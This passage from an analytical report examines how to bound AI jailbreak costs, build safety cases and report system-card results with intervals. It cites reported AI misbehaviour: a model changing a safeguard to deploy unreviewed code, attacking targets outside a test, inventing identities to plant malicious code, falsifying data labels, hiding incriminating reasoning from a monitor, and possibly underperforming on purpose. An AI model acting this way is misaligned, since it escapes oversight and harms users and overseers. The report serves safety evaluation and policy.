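| Domain | Grok 4.5, careful | Grok 4.5, wasteful | Gemini 3.1 Pro, careful | Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasteful |
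|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Skipping the screening step makes a jailbreak about 5 to 11 times as expensive to find, although the safeguards are the same. How the cost is calculated can also change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but cyber is the most expensive of the four in this table. Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in every row, and Timm and colleagues found the same order of models at every setting they tried.

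### What a failed search supports

The successful attacks on Grok 4.5 prove that defeating its safeguards costs at most $3,700, the price of the whole random search. The $58 figure is an average. An attacker who tried the same candidates in random order would need about 16 attempts on average to find the first universal jailbreak, but could need more.

An unsuccessful search for a jailbreak does not prove a minimum cost of finding one. The "above $14,000" estimate applies the zero-failure bound to candidate jailbreaks. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of candidates of that kind work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would therefore need to test more than 333 candidates on average to find one that works. Multiplying this number by the cost of testing one candidate gives the estimate in dollars. In general, if a search costs S dollars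 and finds nothing, the estimated average cost of finding a jailbreak this way is at least about S/3.

Timm and colleagues claim more than the calculation supports when they write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker must spend at least $14,200 to find it. The calculation gives a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding one within the first 333.

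They also give the same $14,200 for the biology safeguards of Grok 4.5. The random search of that model cost about $3,700 across all five domains, so the S/3 rule would support at most about $1,200. The $14,200 therefore seems to be a common ceiling for every case without a success, not a separate estimate for each model.

Even a well-calculated estimate covers only the kinds of attack in the pool. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These attacks cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had announced an automated technique in February 2026 that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

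Other testers have broken models that withstood FAR.AI's searches. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but The Decoder reports that the institute developed one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested stronger ones. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security company Penligent reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

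The failed searches are still good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist easily available attacks better than the other two models do. The same expert candidates broke Grok 4.5 in 77% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 46%.

The effort behind a failed search also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000 figure.

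### Success rates, computing, money and expert hours

Many tests report a success rate instead of a cost. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its figures for chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of at least one success against the first model and 95% against the second.

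*TRACE* (2026) gives a formula for converting a success rate into a cost:

cost per success = average effort per request / success rate.

If an attacker uses an average of 20 queries on each request and succeeds on 25% of requests, each success takes an average of 80 queries. The same calculation works for dollars or hours.

The success rate alone can hide large differences in effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested one attack on three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Within ten tries, the attack succeeded on 94% to 99% of requests for all three. But the average computing needed to reach a 50% success rate rose from 8.2 trillion operations for the smallest model to 22.8 trillion for the largest.

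The results also show that a ranking can depend on the attack. Extra safety training lowered one attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75% but raised another's from 36% to 67%, so a tester who used only one of these attacks would be wrong about how the training affected the other.

Expert hours come closer to measuring the effort of a skilled attacker who learns from each attempt. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The time also varied by subject, with five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

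| Unit | If the model changes | If the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Comparable with the same requests, judge and number of attempts | A different attack can reverse the ranking |
| Queries | Comparable, but a query may cost more on one model than another | Depends on how well the attacker chooses them |
| Computing | Comparable, but outsiders can't calculate it for a model of unknown size | Puts different attacks on one scale, but the amount needed still varies |
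| Money | Changes with the provider's prices, even if the safeguards don't | Depends on the attacker's tools and labour costs |
| Expert hours | Comparable if the same team does the work | Depends on skill and experience |

The figures in all of these units change with the attacker. Rankings can be more stable. A separate test suite from the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. A new model still needs its own test, because Davies finds only a weak link between general ability and resistance to jailbreaks.

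### After a patch or a new public attack

As long as the model, its safeguards and its price stay the same, new attacks can only lower the demonstrated upper bound on the cost of defeating the safeguards. A patch creates a different system. If the patch blocks the known jailbreaks, the old bound no longer applies, and the new system has no demonstrated bound until someone breaks it.

An update can also strengthen some safeguards but not others. Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks among the expert candidates for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many or more for Grok 4.5.

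Publishing a jailbreak can let others defeat a model's safeguards with almost no money or effort, even if the jailbreak was hard to discover. It may also work on later models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

An estimated minimum can become outdated even if nobody changes the model, because it doesn't account for attacks invented later. A model's name also may not identify its version. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name, while some of its products kept using the July version. FAR.AI's result is from July, so it may not apply to the August version.

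### Which failures become public

The public can set a demonstrated bound only from failures it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that current reporting rules keep many of these failures hidden. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay approved researchers for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's non-disclosure terms cover even flaws it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

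A developer may therefore know of a much cheaper attack than the public does. Developers also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of a flaw could help someone sue the developer later.

Disclosure can also have immediate consequences. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials learned within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June that researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from public use. Anthropic later opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing.

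Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, similar to one that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would give developers a limited time to fix a jailbreak, then let the researcher publish. It would also report how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

Comparing the severity of jailbreaks would require a shared scale. When Anthropic published a draft scale, it noted that no shared one existed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026. It grades jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, their scope and their ease of use. Reporting a demonstrated bound requires less information, because a developer could publish what the jailbreak achieved, what resources it took and which version it broke without revealing how it worked.

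### An entry for each model

The entries below combine FAR.AI's results with the other known failures. Without a proof, the lower end of every interval is zero.

| Model | Demonstrated bound on cost | Searches that found nothing | Date of tests or reports | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 on average, with FAR.AI's toolkit | Biology: 1,500 candidates | Week of 13 July 2026 | No proof |
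| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 on average, with FAR.AI's toolkit | Biology: 1,000 random candidates | Week of 29 June 2026 | No proof |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hours of expert work for cyber requests, before launch; OpenAI has since blocked the reported attacks | All domains: 1,500 candidates | Before launch in July 2026; week of 13 July 2026 | No proof |
| Claude Fable 5 | No published cost; companies reportedly broke its cyber safeguards | All domains: 1,500 candidates | June 2026; week of 13 July 2026 | No proof |

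## Safety cases: carrying intervals through an argument

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know facts such as the cost of a jailbreak, what the model can do, who might misuse it and how quickly the developer could withdraw it. A safety case combines such facts in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the evidence for one step of the argument is an interval, the conclusion is an interval too.

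### An inability case for cyberattacks

The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out the structure of such a case for cyberattacks but has no results for a real model.

The template consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Some arguments split a claim into parts, and others replace a claim that nobody can check directly with one that a test can settle. Each argument depends on a side-claim, for example that the parts cover the whole claim or that the test resembles the real task. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step.

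The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer supports it in four steps:

1. List the ways the model could help an attacker and examine the easiest. For example, the model might help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model that can't do this probably can't help with harder attacks.
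2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as exercises in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
3. Set a limit on the score, ideally by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search.
4. Test the model and show that it scores below the limit.

Tests can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has foreseen, so the developer promises to monitor the model's use, revise the safety case when circumstances change and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could spread faster than monitoring detects it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

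They use a verbal standard, "no unacceptable risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably check a model against a numerical standard. They also treat every claim as true or false, and suggest that later work should give each claim a probability.

### What a failed test leaves open

The fourth step wrongly treats a low score as proof of low ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task proves a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better prompts, tools or training. Capability tests therefore supply a demonstrated lower bound on ability but leave the upper bound vacuous, and the safety case needs the upper bound because lower ability is safer here.

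The unproved part of the interval can be large. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies its tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

Developers can try to close the gap with stronger elicitation, meaning more effort to bring out what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues recommend refining prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little improvement. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for misuse in principle, because evaluators only have to do better than the attackers. Evaluators may also have an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if attackers steal the model, and a state might have better training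 material, such as a private database of software flaws. Attackers might therefore get more out of the model even after one team of evaluators has run out of ideas.

A model might also underperform on purpose. Extra training on correct solutions may reveal the hidden ability, but evaluators can't supply solutions to attacks that no human has discovered.

The other common substitute is a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the limit well below the dangerous level to leave room for some later improvement. Like the spare rounds of AES, the margin isn't a proved bound, so it can be too narrow. If a developer had considered 20% on the buffer overflow test dangerous and set the limit at 10%, GPT-4 Turbo would have passed with 5%, and the new scaffolding would then have raised its score far above both figures.

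Developers also rely on a margin between one model and the next. They look for milder "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that both kinds of ability may appear together.

### Seven components and 95% confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up the suggestion to put probabilities on the claims. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers first check that an argument is logically sound and then calculate how much confidence it deserves.

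They expanded one small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The expanded argument has seven components: evidence for each of three steps, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and a side-claim that no time passes between the steps. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
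|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| No delay between the steps | – | 80% |

If the components are independent, the chance that all seven hold is the product of the percentages, which is 17%. A more cautious method subtracts the total doubt from 100% to get a lower limit on confidence. Here the doubts total 40 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 150%, so the lower limit is zero. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the second doesn't need it, because its lower limit is valid however the components are related.

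It also cannot exceed the chance of the least certain component, 60%. If we don't know how the components depend on each other, the seven figures support an interval from 0 to 60%, and the 17% is one point inside it.

For 95% confidence in the whole claim, either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 100 components, the cautious method would require 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. They leave open whether any practical method could provide the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

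Part of the difficulty is that every added component lowers the total, so a thorough case can score worse than a vague one. Supporting the same claim with two different kinds of evidence would raise the total, but the example doesn't do this. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise using the totals only to compare versions of a case or find its weak points. Practitioners are more sceptical. Of the 19 in interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view.

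The argument also needs a source for its component probabilities. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 kinds of expert, to estimate probabilities and revise them after seeing one another's answers. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, and gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model could hide its abilities despite extra training. Ten runs produced similar figures, but copies of one model can share the same mistake, so their agreement is little evidence of accuracy.

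A developer can include a probability limit in the safety claim itself, for example "the probability of cyber harm above $1 billion is at most 2%". The developer may be more confident in this weaker claim than in a claim that there is no risk. The claim could also give an interval, with the developer's confidence in the supporting argument stated separately. Conservative Bayesian inference can then combine the limit with the remaining doubt about the argument.

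### Two barriers with unknown dependence

Suppose an attacker must get past two barriers, the model's refusal training and a filter on its answers. For a specified set of attacks, the first barrier fails with a probability between 0.02 and 0.30, and the second with a probability between 0.10 and 1.00. The lower bounds come from demonstrated failures. The 0.30 comes from a proof, and the filter's upper bound is 1.00 because nobody has proved anything about it.

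If the two failure probabilities are a and b, these limits hold whatever the dependence between them:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ chance that at least one fails ≤ min(1, a + b)

The two barriers can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, which sets the upper limit in the first line. The upper limit in the second line is again the sum of the doubts. Substituting the endpoints of the two intervals gives the first column of results below. The second column assumes the barriers fail independently, so the chance that both fail is a × b.

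| | Dependence unknown | Failures independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both barriers fail | 0 to 0.30 | 0.002 to 0.30 |
| At least one fails | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.118 to 1.00 |

The first row applies when either barrier is enough for safety, and the second applies when both must work, as with the seven components.

The guaranteed limit on the attack success rate is 0.30, and the filter does not lower it, since the filter might fail every time. Multiplying the observed failure rates, 0.02 and 0.10, gives one success in 500 attempts, and the guaranteed limit is 150 times higher. A developer who reported that product as the attack success rate could understate the risk, because even if the failures were independent, it would be the lowest rate consistent with the evidence.

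Barriers sometimes fail completely. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months on one group of exchanges. When Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, it also downgraded the verdict it had published in February. A test of the filters would not have revealed the problem, because they weren't running on those exchanges.

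Independence matters more once both barriers have useful upper limits. If a proof lowered the filter's limit to 0.20, the chance that both fail would be at most 0.20 with unknown dependence and 0.06 with independence. Using the lower figure requires evidence of independence, because barriers often share weaknesses. For example, a request in code might get past the model's training and produce a coded answer that the filter can't read. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a real case at Anthropic, in which a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe that the company was studying.

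The developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring how the filter performs on attacks that have got past the model. If a proof showed that the filter fails on at most half of those attacks, the chance that both fail would be at most 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Testing alone would give only an estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

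### Risk ratings in words

Developers' published conclusions are often much less precise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and rates each in words:

| Risk | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
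| New types of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Only the last rating separates the level of risk from the uncertainty about it. The others express both in one word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell whether the company's best estimate rose or only the range of plausible values widened. Intervals would have shown which end moved, as in a change from 0.1–1% to 0.1–5% (invented figures).

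Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on a chain of claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If one reader takes these to mean 1% and 80%, the chance that the misalignment exists and nobody prevents the harm is at most 0.2%. Another reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets an upper bound of 4.5%, more than 20 times as high.

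Bowman explains that Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because "safety case", as used in other fields, suggests rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have. The company had planned three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't try, and that staff would stop it if it did. None was strong enough, because unmonitored models could already do considerable harm, rare lapses were impossible to rule out, and the monitoring was incomplete. Anthropic instead assembled dozens of smaller claims and applied them to each route to catastrophe, which took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

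This is a good reason not to publish a single precise probability, but a weaker one against publishing a range, because a range can be as wide as the evidence requires.

The same risk rating can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports it. In March 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found weaknesses in the reasoning and was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. But in its May review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating of "very low".

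### The safety engineers' criticism

Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term but not the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases for focusing mostly on whether to release a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards early and change the design to control them. Those design decisions make an aircraft engine safe, and tests are only part of the evidence for its safety.

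A safety case written after development can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template's structure. Its claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

The criticism is strongest for inability arguments, which depend on one-sided tests of the finished model. Starting earlier would add other evidence, such as a decision to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons, but that evidence wouldn't necessarily provide a proven bound. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. AI developers can't easily give firm guarantees because they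 have no complete blueprint of how a model works.

Goemans and colleagues presented their template as a proof of concept, and it includes a plan for revising the case after release. Bowman's account suggests that making a safety case can be useful beyond approving a decision, because studying a deployed model showed Anthropic which security problems and research methods deserved more attention.

### Whether companies will make high-assurance cases

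Some people doubt that AI companies will ever make a high-assurance case for their most dangerous models, which would mean showing that the risk of catastrophe is very small. Suppose the target is a risk of at most 0.25%, and the evidence has lowered the estimated chance that a model secretly pursues harmful goals to 3%. To meet the target, the remaining safeguards could fail in at most one in 12 of the cases where the model does pursue such goals. The company would also have to rule out other routes to catastrophe, including theft of the model by a powerful state.

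A company that couldn't make a safety case might have to pause for years while its competitors continued. Even a cautious company might decide it could reduce overall risk more by staying at the frontier. On this view, a safety case that nobody will act on has little value, so developers should concentrate on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases distort developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply addresses the objection to the method but not the doubt about incentives. Bowman's more modest advice to other developers is that it is worth doing "an okay job now". A company that falls short of the 0.25% target could still publish the interval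 it can support, and outsiders would see how far the upper end is from the target.

A separate proposal is to put bounds on the safety measures themselves. People would name measures that would clearly be enough, however impractical, and measures that clearly wouldn't, then try to narrow the gap. Someone might suggest that understanding every neuron in a model would be enough, and a critic could reply that this might still not reveal the model's plans. Detecting any single catastrophic action would not be enough, because many smaller actions could add up to a catastrophe. The exercise lets people discuss what safety requires before they argue about what is feasible. Its bounds are judgements about those requirements, so they can't replace an interval claim about a particular system.

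## System cards: what they print and what an interval entry would add

Most of the test results that could support a safety case reach the public in a model card or system card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record that breaks results down by group. Face-recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and the errors were discovered only after the systems were in use.

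Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to explain how they had estimated the uncertainty of each measure, and to give "confidence interval values when possible". Intervals matter more when results are broken down by group, because each group contains fewer examples. If a classifier errs on 10% of images, the 95% interval extends about two percentage points either side with 1,000 images and about eight with 50. Their sample card for a smile detector gives four error rates for each age and gender group, with 95% intervals calculated by measuring each rate again on many random redraws of the test images.

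These intervals cover only sampling error. Mitchell and colleagues recommended including challenging cases in the test data, but they didn't ask for a proved bound or the worst result anyone had obtained. They treated adversarial testing and outside audits as separate tools that could make up for a card's main weakness, which is that its accuracy depends on its writer's integrity.

### Safety figures for GPT-6 Astra

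Developers have since moved adversarial tests into their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, combines OpenAI's own tests with results from outside testers. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| Failure | Tester | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys hidden instructions, per query | OpenAI | 0.21% | No sample size in the text |
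| Agent obeys hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 8.5%, using 1,810 attacks | Depends on how the attacks are grouped |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 34 of 54,218 tasks | 0.04% to 0.09% |
| Attacks outside a hacking exercise, internet rules unstated | UK AI Security Institute | 60 of 499 runs | 9% to 15% |
| The same, internet use explicitly forbidden | UK AI Security Institute | 2 of 500 runs | 0.05% to 1.4% |
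| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 17 of 10,000 runs | 0.10% to 0.27% |

None of these figures has a proved bound.

The first two rows concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. If each attempt succeeded independently at OpenAI's rate of 0.21%, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 3.1% of cases. Reaching Gray Swan's 8.5% would take a rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times OpenAI's. The two tests used different attacks, so both figures can be correct. But a reader who saw only that Astra resists 99.79% of attacks would underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

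For the simulated coding work, OpenAI took tasks that its staff had given its coding agent and had Astra write the next turn of each, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded the severity of any misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags, including one for changing a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks, so Astra had 53% fewer. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 70% for that reduction.

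Misbehaviour that the monitor missed is probably a larger source of uncertainty here than sampling error. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could account for some of the reduction.

The hacking exercises show how much a result can depend on the test. OpenAI planted a vulnerable service next to some very hard exercises to see whether a model would attack it instead of solving the exercise. Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Astra simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 12% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, in some cases by inventing identities to get malicious code into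 open-source projects. OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of attacks in its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. The institute says that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that it isn't yet clear how much this affected its behaviour.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, obtained one of the narrowest intervals in the table. It also saw no false labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, which gives a zero-failure bound of 0.015%. But Apollo doesn't regard its low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

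The card also gives rates that are hard to interpret without a sample size. In tests of office work, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of tasks, and in 3.0% when it had instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI describes this as a reduction. With independent samples, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 30,000 tasks in each condition, and the table doesn't give the number of tasks. The rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% with the instructions.

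### Refusals as a source of two-ended scores

OpenAI already reports two scores for some tests of biological knowledge. Astra refuses many of the questions, so the raw score may understate its capability. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
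| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

The two scores work like BEAVER's bounds, which count the unresolved branches first as safe and then as harmful. On the tacit knowledge test, the raw score alone would put Astra below the threshold, but the two scores together show that the test can't determine whether Astra is below it.

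As with any capability test, the higher score isn't a proven upper bound on what Astra can do, and OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities". With 108 questions, sampling error could also be as much as nine points in either direction, so even the protocol result isn't clearly below its threshold.

### Which version a figure describes

Models with similar names can have different safeguards. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable for biology and cybersecurity. Such configurations are easy to confuse. Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the June card for the previous pair, two days after publishing it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model that can run in two modes, one of which uses a single agent.

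Safeguards can also change during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of Astra's successor, all built on the same underlying model. When asked for help evading screening, an early variant without the external biology filters rarely refused, while the variants with full production safeguards always did. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, told OpenAI about the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Within the same few weeks, a report could accurately have said that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests or that it always did, depending on the variant tested.

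### What rules and standards require

The law requires developers to disclose risks but largely lets them choose which statistics to report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a jailbreak that a tester finds before release doesn't normally count. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

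The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to leave a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that attackers get around. Signatories report the details to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish all of them. None of these rules requires developers to publish a figure's sampling error next to the worst known failure.

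Technical guidance covers sampling error in more detail. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of AI benchmarks, and warns that common methods may "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty" or confuse different notions of performance, such as a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The second is more uncertain, because another set of questions might have been harder.

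NIST recommends estimating this wider accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, and tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It also separates the sources of variation, which would help a reader see whether more questions or more answers per question would narrow the interval.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate draft of voluntary practices. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Both NIST documents concern benchmarks, so they can improve the sampling-error part of an entry but don't explain how to report a search for the worst case.

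*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Reviewers give a model report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which of the standard's recommendations developers would struggle to follow. Reviewers could score interval entries the same way. For example, an entry that gave an attack's success rate but not the effort behind it might earn half a point.

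### A draft entry

The entry below uses Gray Swan's prompt-injection result, because it comes from an outside tester and specifies the number of attempts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Probability that at least one of 15 attempts makes the agent take a harmful action, averaged over the test's scenarios |
| Version | GPT-6 Astra, the checkpoint with safeguards enabled that Gray Swan tested |
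| Threat model | The attacker can hide instructions in material that the agent reads during coding, tool use or computer use, and has 15 attempts per scenario |
| Demonstrated bound | At least 8.5%. Published 3 September 2026. The 1,810 attacks came from contests held up to April 2026. Cost and hours not stated |
| Proved bound | |
| Sampling error | Not stated. About 7.2% to 9.9% if the result came from 1,810 independent trials; probably wider, because attacks share scenarios |
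| Revise if | The model or its safeguards change; an attack exceeds 8.5% under this threat model; someone proves a limit; a tester finds an error; or six months pass |

Because the entry has no proved bound, the interval runs from 8.5% to 100%. The original card contains most of this information, but the entry makes some of its limits easier to see. The attacks are at least four months older than the card, so they probably weren't designed for Astra, and attacks that adapt to Astra's responses might do better. Without a figure for cost or hours, a later tester who reaches 12% can't tell whether the new attack is better or just used more money or time.

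The property should state the number of attempts because the 8.5% can't be converted to a rate for a different number of attempts without further assumptions. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally vulnerable, an attacker with 150 attempts would succeed in 59% of scenarios, but if 8.5% of scenarios fail every time and the rest never fail, the figure would still be 8.5%. OpenAI reports its multi-turn jailbreak tests as a curve that shows how often the model withstands every attempt as the number of attempts grows. A curve like this would be better in the entry than a single number.

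An interval entry needs a quantity that someone has measured or bounded, and some risks have no such quantity. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or experimental data. For harm on this scale, a developer can give a range but should label it as expert judgement.

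### Practical objections

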